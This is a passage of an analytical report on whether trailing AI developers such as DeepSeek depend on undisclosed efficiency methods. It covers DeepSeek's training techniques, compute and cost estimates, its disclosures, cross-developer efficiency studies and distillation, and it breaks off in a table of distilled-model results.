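Of DeepSeek's methods, overlapping communication with computation most directly addresses the H800's slow connections. The experts of a large model don't fit on one chip, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. In V3 this took about as long as the computation itself, so a chip that did the two in turn would have spent about half its time waiting. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, works on two batches of text at once, so that the data for one can travel while the chips compute on the other. Perfect overlap would halve the training time. To move the data, DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, which left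 15 percent fewer for the model's own calculations.

DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one, a method called multi-token prediction, so that it would learn more from the same text. The extra prediction also speeds up text generation. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. If the model predicts two tokens at once and checks the second during the next step, it needs fewer fetches. DeepSeek found that 85 to 90 percent of the second-token predictions were right and that V3 could generate text 1.8 times as fast.

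The last method, group relative policy optimization, belongs to R1. DeepSeek taught R1 to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual algorithm needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should go. DeepSeek's algorithm drops the second model and compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. An attempt with reward r receives the score

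A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and four are correct. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training shifts the model towards the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. The method requires many attempts at each problem, but it saves the memory and computation that the second model would have used.

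Some of these ideas came from the leaders. Google researchers published a large mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and Meta researchers published work on multi-token prediction in 2024. DeepSeek's own contributions were latent attention, the reinforcement learning algorithm and much of the engineering that made mixture of experts and 8-bit training work at this size. To the extent that DeepSeek's efficiency came from American publications, it gave no advantage that disclosure could take away, because competitors could already read the same publications.

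### What the V3 run cost

V3's training compute follows from two figures that DeepSeek published, the 37 billion parameters used per token and the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This accounts for most of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1.

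DeepSeek also reported how long its chips ran. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter essay, quotes 180,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million hours for the main stage of training, which is 54 days on 2,048 chips. Dividing the compute by the chip time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can in theory do about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones, so DeepSeek got roughly 35 percent of the 16-bit maximum or 17 percent of the 8-bit maximum. The true rate was slightly higher, because the formula leaves out part of the attention step.

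This rate is ordinary for large training runs, so the reported hours are believable. DeepSeek did not need hidden chips to complete this run in the time it reported. Outsiders can confirm the parameter count from the published model, but they have to take the token count on trust.

Willison's blog post *deepseek v3* compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's dense model. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, using 30.84 million chip hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. By the same formula, training Llama took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also eleven times V3's compute. Both companies therefore got about 330 trillion useful operations per second from each chip, averaged over all the hours they reported.

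DeepSeek's entire saving in chip hours relative to Meta came from using fewer parameters per token, 37 billion instead of 405 billion. Its 8-bit arithmetic and overlapped communication let it match Meta's computing rate per chip despite slower connections and a design that has to send much more data between chips. Of these two techniques, only the 8-bit arithmetic should help a leader with fast connections about as much as it helped DeepSeek.

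The well-known $5.6 million cost of training V3 is an estimate. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The total includes the main training stage, 119,000 hours preparing the model for longer texts, and 5,000 hours of final training on instructions and reasoning. DeepSeek said the figure excluded its earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, data, and the development of the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3.

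According to *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, the $5.6 million is probably only a small part of the total. DeepSeek's own figures support this. At $2 an hour per chip, running 2,048 chips for a full year would cost about $36 million, and the V3 run took less than two months. heise online also relays claims that DeepSeek had many more chips, in which case its research could have cost far more. The company later used the same method to price R1's additional training at $294,000, which also excludes the cost of V3 itself.

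Interconnects treats compute figures as part of how a company presents itself, and a low figure for the final run was certainly good publicity. That figure is still the right one for comparing V3's final run with another model's, such as Llama's. It is misleading as an estimate of the cost of developing V3 from scratch, because most of that cost goes to finding out which methods work. A rival that reads DeepSeek's papers can skip much of this work.

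### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek's next important method built on Hyper-Connections, a design that ByteDance researchers published in 2024, and had little to do with slow connections. In a standard model, each layer adds its result to a running total, so information from the early layers can pass through the whole stack unchanged. Hyper-Connections replaces the single total with several parallel streams, and the model learns how to mix them at every layer. This adds capacity with almost no extra arithmetic.

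It also becomes unstable in large models, as the DeepSeek paper *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed. The mixing repeats at every layer, so small amplifications multiply. An 8 percent increase per layer, for example, compounds to more than 2,000-fold after 100 layers. *mHC* reports a worst-case amplification of about 3,000-fold in a model with 27 billion parameters, where the loss suddenly rose about 12,000 steps into training.

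DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, restricts the mixing to a form of averaging. The model mixes its streams using a small square table of weights. No weight may be negative, and every row and column must add up to one. Mixing under these rules cannot amplify the signal overall. Applying two such tables in succession is equivalent to applying a third that obeys the same rules, so adding layers doesn't bring the amplification back. The method enforces the rules by rescaling the columns and rows in turn until both add up to one.

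DeepSeek tested the method at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters and reported that it kept the benefits of Hyper-Connections as the models grew. With four streams, it added 6.7 percent to training time. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), which proposes a competing design, agrees that the restriction restores stability but argues that it limits what the model can express. Because that criticism supports a rival method, it needs independent testing as much as DeepSeek's claims do.

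This looks like a scale-dependent method. It solves a problem that grows with model size, so a leader with much larger training runs might gain more from it than DeepSeek does. Yet DeepSeek published it in December 2025, months before the report on its V4 models, which use it.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, a large one called Pro and a small one called Flash. The formula used for V3 gives their approximate training compute:

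| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Flash is the better evidence of progress in efficiency. DeepSeek compared it with V3.2, an updated model of the same size as V3, before either had received its final training. On the 24 tests, all run by DeepSeek itself, Flash scored higher on 17, lower on six and about the same on one, although its training took a quarter less compute than the original V3 run. It was clearly worse on some programming and mathematics tests, scoring 57 percent on BigCodeBench, for example, compared with 64 percent for V3.2.

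DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for Pro as for V3, so it did not rely on better methods alone. Pro still took only about a quarter of the compute Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. DeepSeek estimated that Pro was three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning tests.

V4's largest reported savings are in handling very long texts. With ordinary attention, a model that has read a million tokens compares each new token with all million of them, in every layer. V4 alternates between two kinds of layer that avoid this:

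- Compressed sparse attention merges the stored entries for every four tokens into one, which leaves 250,000. A fast, low-precision calculation scores these, and Pro then applies full attention only to the 1,024 with the highest scores.
- Heavily compressed attention merges the entries for every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800, and applies attention to all of them.

Both also keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

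At a million tokens, Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token that V3.2 needs and 10 percent of the cache. Flash needs 10 percent of the operations and 7 percent of the cache. These savings are in running the models, and they depend on the length of the text. Pro uses a third more parameters per token than V3.2, so it probably needs more operations on a short text. The methods help most with long documents and with AI agents, which accumulate long records as they work. These uses would otherwise take up a large share of a small company's chips.

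DeepSeek also refined how it hides slow communication. The new version divides the experts into small groups and starts computing on each group as soon as its data arrives, while the next group's data is still travelling. In ordinary use it was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good implementations without the technique, and up to 1.96 times as fast in work where delays matter most, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested the scheme on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, which suggests it could ease a move to Chinese hardware.

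DeepSeek both publishes methods and adopts ones that others have published, as it did in V4. It trained most of the model with Muon, a published rule for adjusting parameters that lets a model reach a given quality in fewer steps. For the final stage, it trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, using the reinforcement learning algorithm from R1, and then distilled them into a single model. *DeepSeek-V4* credits OpenAI publications for two smaller techniques, one of which helped to stabilize training.

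### What was published and what was kept

DeepSeek has released the trained parameters of V3, R1 and V4 for anyone to download. The accompanying papers and code cover a good deal of the rest:

| Area | Published | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Equations, layer sizes, learning rates and batch sizes | Most of the designs it tried and rejected |
| Code | Programs for running the models and important low-level routines | The complete training system |
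| Data | Number of tokens, broad categories and some filtering rules | The texts themselves and their exact proportions |
| Compute | Chip hours for V3's final run | Compute used for research and failed runs |

DeepSeek published much more than the model's parameters. For V4, it disclosed its learning-rate schedule and the order in which it lengthened the training texts. It also released MegaMoE, the program that carries out its new overlapping scheme on Nvidia chips. A rival can adopt MegaMoE instead of devising the scheme and doing much of the engineering itself.

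DeepSeek even disclosed some of what it learned from problems during training. V4's loss sometimes rose suddenly, and returning to an earlier saved version did not keep the spikes from recurring. DeepSeek traced the problem to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse, and found two remedies.

One remedy has the router choose experts using a slightly older version of its parameters. This adds about 20 percent to training time while it is active, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a sudden rise and later returned to normal training. The other remedy cuts off extreme values, for example by keeping one set of numbers between −10 and 10. *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges that DeepSeek does not fully understand why the remedies work and says the company is "sharing them openly" so that others can study them.

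One would expect a secretive company to guard this kind of practical knowledge most carefully, because without disclosure, rivals could acquire it only through their own expensive failures. DeepSeek's R1 paper similarly described two approaches that had not worked: scoring each step of the model's reasoning and searching through a tree of partial solutions. But these are selected examples, and a complete record of experiments would show a rival many more failed approaches to avoid.

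The largest gap in DeepSeek's disclosures is the training data. Willison observes that V3's 14.8 trillion tokens are described as diverse and of high quality but "not otherwise documented." DeepSeek disclosed somewhat more about V4's data, though not enough for anyone to rebuild the collection. It removed automatically generated and templated web pages, gave priority to scientific papers and other long documents, and, in a later stage of training, added examples of agents at work.

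It is unknown how much of DeepSeek's efficiency depends on its data. DeepSeek attributes Flash's advantage over V3.2 to improvements in architecture, data and training together, without separating their effects. Suppose, for illustration, that DeepSeek's methods make its compute four times as effective as that of a rival that knows none of them, and that data and other unpublished knowledge account for a factor of 1.5. Once the rival has adopted the published methods, a disclosure rule could remove only that remaining factor. The Institute for Progress estimate implies a little over three months of lead per doubling. At that rate, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to about two months, compared with six and a half for the full factor of four.

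DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that trailing developers depend on secret methods. It chose to publish most of its known methods, usually when it released the model that used them and in one important case earlier. It would still have something to lose under a rule that covered its data, full training code and research records. If a rule covered only the design of its models and the compute behind them, rivals would learn little that they could not already read.

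This conclusion may not apply to other companies. DeepSeek became the best-known case partly because it published how efficient V3 was, which outsiders could not have learned otherwise. A company that kept equally good methods secret would have attracted less attention, or observers might have attributed its results to hidden chips or distillation. DeepSeek could also be withholding methods unknown to outsiders, though the detail of its papers makes a large hidden advantage less likely.

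Voluntary publication also lets DeepSeek decide what to release and when. It could stop publishing if it made a discovery that put it ahead of everyone. A binding disclosure rule would take away that choice, and a developer may reasonably object to losing it even if it has no important secret today.

### Why a trailing developer publishes

Liang explained his reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He argued that keeping a technology closed protects a company only briefly when the technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's team and the experience it accumulates as the company's lasting advantage. He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that doing so attracted talented people, who take pride in seeing others follow their work.

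If he is right, a developer's position depends more on how fast it finds new methods than on the methods it already has. But it is easier for a company backed by a hedge fund to say it loses nothing by publishing than it is for a company that depends on selling its models.

In 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a related commercial argument for releasing Llama. He said that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did little harm to its revenue, and that Meta would benefit when outside developers improved the tools around them. A Chinese company has a further reason to release its models, because foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to China can run an open model on their own computers.

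Reputation is another likely motive. Interconnects describes the V3 paper as a direct challenge to Meta for the title of leading open-weight laboratory. To make that challenge, DeepSeek had to show what it had done and how little compute it had used. Claims of unusual efficiency are hard to believe without the methods behind them, so a reputation for efficiency requires more disclosure than a high test score does.

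DeepSeek may also hope that publishing will lead to better chips. In its V3 paper, it asked chip designers for separate hardware to handle communication, which would free the 20 processing units it had set aside on each chip for that work. It also asked for more precise addition of 8-bit results and built-in support for giving small groups of numbers their own scales. Each request came from a difficulty DeepSeek had just described, and chip designers could hardly have judged the requests without knowing its methods.

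The V4 paper contains a more exact request. Each time an expert in V4-Pro processes a token, the chip performs about 132 million operations and moves about 21,500 bytes, a ratio of 6,144 operations per byte. As long as the ratio of a chip's computing speed to its connection speed stays below this value, all communication can in principle happen during the computation.

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second would need a connection of about 163 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek advises designers to aim for this ratio, because a faster connection would bring little benefit. It also recommends faster signalling between chips, and a larger power reserve because its programs keep the processor, memory and network busy at the same time.

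DeepSeek would benefit if chipmakers followed this advice, because new chips would then suit its models. V4 already stores its experts' parameters in a 4-bit format. This format is no faster on existing hardware, but future chips could in theory process it a third more efficiently. Chip designers do not compete with DeepSeek to sell models, so they can use its knowledge without taking its customers.

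The benefit to DeepSeek is uncertain, however. Nvidia had already announced support for small-group scaling in its next generation of chips when DeepSeek asked for it, so the request cannot have been the cause. Export controls may also keep DeepSeek from buying the chips that American designers improve with its help, while its American competitors can buy them freely. Huawei is a more promising audience, because DeepSeek can buy its chips. DeepSeek could have advised Huawei in private, but publication also reaches other Chinese chipmakers and the programmers who write software for their chips. A rule requiring DeepSeek to disclose the same details only to a government inspector would bring it none of these benefits.

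## Statistical evidence: whether trailing developers are more efficient

DeepSeek is only one company, so testing whether trailing developers in general get more from their compute requires comparing many models from many companies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

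### A comparison of 809 models

Their measure of capability is MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They calculated training compute as six operations per parameter for each training token, the formula used above for DeepSeek's models, and then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The left side converts the score into log-odds, a scale without a ceiling, on which going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. β is the gain from ten times as much compute. The remaining terms account for the period of the model's release (δ), the company that made it (ν) and variation specific to the individual model that the other terms don't explain (ε).

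Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.789 to the log-odds, so an effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e/0.789). After controlling for compute and developer, models from the last nine months of the sample scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than those from its first year, which is equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. Mertens and colleagues interpret this gain as shared progress, meaning methods that spread through the whole field. On a mathematics test, the factor was 11.

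At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model of the first year, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent, and the best model of the last nine months, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent. GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much compute, and the log-odds of its score were 2.5 higher. The extra compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress added 0.7, and the change of developer added 0.3. The residual subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's.

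Differences between developers explain little of the frontier's progress because compute grew so much over the period. But at any one date, the leader has perhaps sixteen times the trailing developer's compute, and a fourfold efficiency advantage for the trailing developer would offset half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Differences between developers can therefore matter a great deal to their relative position.

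Mertens and colleagues compared ten major developers with a group of small ones. They report factors of 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. The other factors in this table come from applying the same formula to their coefficients.

| Developer | Country | Efficiency factor | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 | No |
| Meta | US | 4.8 | Borderline |
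| Google | US | 6.2 | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7.0 | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | 8.7 | No |
| OpenAI | US | 10 | No |
| xAI | US | 13 | No |
| 01.AI | China | 23 | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | 60.5 | Yes |
| Nvidia | US | 61 | Yes |

The three Chinese companies are spread across the table. Their geometric mean is about 7, compared with 14 for the seven American companies, though the American figure falls to 8 without Microsoft and Nvidia. The table therefore gives no evidence that Chinese developers were more efficient as a group. Mertens and colleagues also checked whether companies that train smaller models are more efficient. They tended to be, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

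The figures for the leaders are especially uncertain. With the effect of compute held fixed, the 95 percent confidence interval for OpenAI's factor runs from about 0.2 to more than 500. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not publish their training compute, so the comparison relies on outside estimates for many of their models. Leaving those models out does not change the general pattern, but it removes the companies that a trailing developer would most want to compare itself with.

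### What a developer factor contains

A developer factor captures every lasting reason why a company's models score better than their compute predicts. These include better training data, engineering and fine-tuning (further training after the main run), as well as teacher models, which other models are trained to imitate. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15 percent on the test, and its listed compute of 10^21.4 FLOP is a fiftieth of what the first model to pass needed. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a much larger model and training the remainder to imitate the original. The listed compute is only enough to train Minitron on about 100 billion tokens, so it leaves out the compute that went into the larger model.

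Secrecy is only one possible source of such an advantage. A company that publishes a method keeps a high developer factor until its rivals adopt the method, and some may never do so. The developer factor can therefore be much larger than the undisclosed efficiency factor if a company publishes most of what it knows, as DeepSeek does.

The factor is also an average for each company over two and a half years, and models from the same developer varied widely around it. After adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If a company's advantage came mainly from a stable set of secret methods, we would expect its models to vary less.

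Another difficulty is the comparison group, because most of the 809 models are versions of other models. Of the models from the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 descend from 211 base models. A small developer that fine-tuned one of Meta's models probably inherited much of Meta's efficiency, so DeepSeek's 2.3 does not mean that it was 2.3 times as efficient as small companies training from scratch.

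A more serious problem is that Mertens and colleagues appear to overstate the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 by a factor of eighteen. They list it at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives if one counts all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the parameters V3 uses for each token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10^24.5. The study thus appears to count the main compute saving from V3's mixture-of-experts design as compute used.

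After allowing for shared progress, V3 comes out about 0.4 times as efficient as Llama 2 70B with the listed compute, and about seven times as efficient with the corrected compute. If the study overcounted compute for all of DeepSeek's models as heavily as for V3, the company's factor would be about 40 instead of 2.3. The real figure must be lower, because DeepSeek also released ordinary dense models in this period. A full correction would also raise the factors of other companies that used mixture of experts, possibly including OpenAI, whose designs are unknown.

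The table is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek was inefficient. But the correction does little to support the argument about disclosure, because the saving the study missed came from a design that DeepSeek had described in full.

The sample also ends in March 2025, two months after R1, so it misses all of the Chinese models that came closest to the American frontier in 2026. It excludes reasoning models because the data did not include the compute they use while answering. Adding ten such models, including OpenAI's o1, made frontier progress appear less dependent on training compute, although training compute remained the largest factor.

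### Gains that grow with scale

A single efficiency factor for each company assumes that its methods work equally well at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs side by side. They wanted to know which improvements had produced the 22,000-fold gain in language model efficiency that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

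Gundlach and colleagues mainly compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary, whereas a transformer can use any earlier token directly. They trained both at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and tuned the learning rate for each. They then subtracted the part of the loss that they estimated no model could remove, and fitted curves showing how the remaining loss fell as compute increased.

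The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5, so the transformer saved more compute when the model had to be better.

The gains from other improvements varied little with scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without four refinements introduced after 2017: newer versions of the activation function, the normalization of values between layers, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule. It was less efficient than the modern one by about the same factor at every scale they tried. Switching from SGD to Adam, both standard methods for adjusting parameters, also gave a roughly constant gain. Most of these refinements improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each.

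The methods also saved less in combination than their individual gains predict. Multiplying those gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, gives a total factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. A company that multiplies the separate savings from its secret methods will probably overestimate their combined value to a rival.

The curves imply a total efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012 when extended to 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit of both depends on the scale of training. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those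 with small ones.

The extrapolation covers six orders of magnitude, and few researchers have studied how to tune large LSTMs, so the exact multiples are unreliable. The difference in slope is better supported. The 7.9-fold gain at the small end and the estimated 352-fold gain of an early transformer in 2023 imply that the transformer's advantage grew about 1.7-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with only 1.26-fold in the theoretical example above. A leader with sixteen times the compute would gain almost twice as much from a method like this as its inventor would.

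A developer that has few chips and can run only small tests will tend to keep methods that show a benefit in those tests. The methods it is most likely to overlook are those whose benefit grows with scale, which are also the most dangerous to disclose. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method may look modest, or even harmful, until someone spends heavily on testing it.

These are differences of degree. DeepSeek's final runs use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundred times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation, so DeepSeek can detect many effects that a university could not. In a model with 27 billion parameters, for example, it found the instability that manifold-constrained hyper-connections fix. But it cannot easily learn how a method performs at ten times its own scale, so it may not know how much it would give away by disclosing the method.

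The experiments did not cover improvements in training data, which may have mattered more than any refinement of the model. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what researchers have measured as better software may come from better data, and some estimates could be off by nearly a factor of ten. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, and datasets from the 9 billion tokens associated with GPT-2 to much larger sets filtered with trained classifiers. On a simple reading of the results, better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

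In the case study's illustration, DeepSeek's data and other unpublished knowledge were worth a factor of 1.5. Comparisons of public datasets suggest the factor could be higher. Gundlach and colleagues cite research in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, while the best new one had a claimed tenfold gain. But no public comparison covers either side's private datasets.

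### How much compute a discovery takes

A shortage of chips may not prevent trailing developers from finding new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

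Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including all the variants in the original paper. Eight H100s running at a third of their maximum speed could do that in about four hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and need only a short test. Some of these nine still need many chips at once, since a method for spreading a model over a large cluster can be tested properly only on a large cluster.

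Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. However, his figures are better evidence about discovering methods than about developing them. They leave out failed experiments and often the later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model, which a company needs to know before it commits a training run to it. They also exclude the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

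The compute used to develop innovations is also rising. Among those that needed a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical cluster will be equivalent to 1,000 H100s and the typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about ten times that much compute to train V4-Pro. A trailing developer could then run a few such projects a year, while the leader could run dozens.

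Interconnected's *chinai mood april 26 may 4 2026* (2026), a visitor's account, describes doctoral students at Chinese universities moving into company laboratories because no university has enough compute to test their ideas. Companies may benefit, since they gain researchers whose ideas would otherwise have gone untested or been published.

According to Epoch AI, a developer with little compute can invent better methods, copy those of its rivals, or train on the outputs of their models, but each approach closes the gap only if it helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones. Epoch AI has doubts about inventing better methods, partly because early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there.

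Epoch AI concedes that OpenAI and Google may not have needed much compute for the major advances it credits to them. Barnett's figure for the transformer supports this, since Google had plenty of chips in 2017 but needed only eight. Google's researchers may have mattered more than its chips, and chips are only one of the things that attract good researchers.

The evidence suggests that trailing developers can invent methods, but it does not show that they do so faster than leading developers. Barnett identified 17 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3, five of which DeepSeek had developed. This share is probably an overestimate, because companies tend to cite their own work.

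### The estimate of four to seven times

Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View make the most direct claim that Chinese developers are more efficient. They published it in May 2026, after a group of analysts spent a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. Huxiu's slightly abridged Chinese version, *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), compares these companies to Toyota, which learned to build better cars at lower cost because steel and capital were scarce. It says they get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as the original scaling laws would predict.

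Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the United States had three times China's usable AI compute in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. At the end of 2025, China therefore had about as much as the United States had two years earlier. They assume that half of China's compute was serving customers, which left Chinese developers with roughly the training compute that American developers had in mid-2023. If capability depended only on compute, Chinese models would have been at least two years behind American ones. DeepSeek put the actual gap at three to six months, and CAISI put it at eight months.

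The size of the estimate is reasonable given these assumptions. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so a difference of 16 months between the expected and observed lags corresponds to a factor of about 6.6. But the calculation treats training efficiency as constant, although it improved everywhere during those years. American developers also get much more from each operation than a 2023 scaling law would predict.

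The American models that Chinese developers match are six to eight months old, so the Chinese developers had those extra months of shared progress to draw on. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, that progress accounts for a factor of 1.7 to 2.1. Dividing the original range by this factor leaves an advantage of roughly two to four times.

This result agrees with the fourfold difference derived earlier from the Institute for Progress estimate, but only weakly confirms it, because both calculations compare a ratio of national or company compute with a lag of about half a year. The inputs are also uncertain. If two-thirds of Chinese compute were available for training instead of half, the advantage would shrink by a quarter. It would grow if the calculation accounted for the number of companies that share China's total, since five companies hold most of the American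 training compute.

Whatever its size, this remainder includes everything except counted compute. Distillation from American models and chips missing from the national total would both raise it. It also includes gains from published methods, which disclosure could not take away because the methods are already public. Huxiu attributes much of the efficiency to an open community in which Chinese companies quickly adopt one another's techniques, and its main example is DeepSeek's latent attention.

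The article also cites DeepSeek's price for V4-Pro of $0.87 per million output tokens, about one twenty-eighth of Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.6, which performs similarly on some tests. This suggests that V4-Pro is cheap to run, but prices also depend on how much profit a company wants, and being cheap to run does not prove that a model was trained efficiently.

### Models of late 2025 and 2026

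No study as large as the 809-model comparison yet covers models released after March 2025. The only evidence for 2026 comes from comparisons of individual models, which show little sign of a Chinese lead in efficiency. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 cites a remark by the head of the programming company Cursor that some leading OpenAI and Anthropic models have close to 1.5 trillion, although OpenAI's newest may be about as large as Kimi K3. On those figures, Kimi K3's wins over Claude Opus 4.8 on some tests would owe more to size than to a better design. scaling01 also judges that Kimi K3 needs more reasoning text than American models to reach an answer, which raises the cost of using it.

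This evidence is weak, because total size is a poor guide to the compute of a mixture-of-experts model, as the error over V3 showed, and the American figures are second-hand. But it is some evidence against the idea that the leading Chinese developer of mid-2026 used its compute unusually efficiently.

Developers with plenty of chips have become more efficient too. According to besthub.dev's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus*, Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 matches its year-older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. That gain may reflect the older model's weakness as much as progress, but a tenfold gain in a year is larger than the whole advantage that Azhar and Petrovic attribute to Chinese developers.

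However, the capability gap has stayed fairly steady while the compute gap may have grown, which could be a sign that trailing developers are more efficient. If the American compute advantage rose from threefold to eightfold, Chinese developers must have made up a further factor of 2.7 in some other way. But Epoch AI tentatively believes that the compute gap has changed little, and that this explains the steady lag in capability. The two accounts lead to opposite conclusions about efficiency, and public figures on company compute are too poor to show which is right.

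The first premise of the argument about disclosure is that trailing developers rely more on undisclosed methods than the leader does. These studies don't establish this for Chinese developers as a group. Their models do better than would be expected from their chips alone, by a factor of perhaps two to four, but published methods and borrowed capabilities could account for most of that. The leaders' own secrets are even harder to measure.

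An individual company could still be an exception. According to Huxiu, TikTok's owner ByteDance is the least open of the large Chinese developers. But it also has more money and compute than any of the others, so it may need secret methods the least.

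## Investigations: distillation and unreported hardware as other explanations

Chinese developers appear to have an efficiency advantage of perhaps two to four times. Some of it may come from distilling American models or from unreported chips rather than from better algorithms.

An efficiency estimate based on the compute cost of one training run, such as DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, leaves out the research behind the run and anything another company's model contributed. An estimate based on a count of a company's or country's chips covers the research but misses unreported chips.

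Suppose a trailing developer appears to be four times as efficient as the leader. If training on the leader's outputs halves the compute it needs, and the developer has a third more chips than outsiders have counted, its own methods make it only 1.5 times as efficient (4 ÷ (2 × 1.33)).

### What distillation can save

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes distilling a rival's model as a way to produce training data. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of its work, but it cannot copy a whole model. The rival's stronger model can also write problems for reinforcement learning or grade the weaker model's attempts at them.

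A developer that distills a stronger model pays for its answers, but not for the research and compute that went into it. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. At $25 per million tokens, roughly Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.6, those tokens would cost about $100,000.

DeepSeek's own work provides the clearest measurements. It trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, with these results on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond):

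| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
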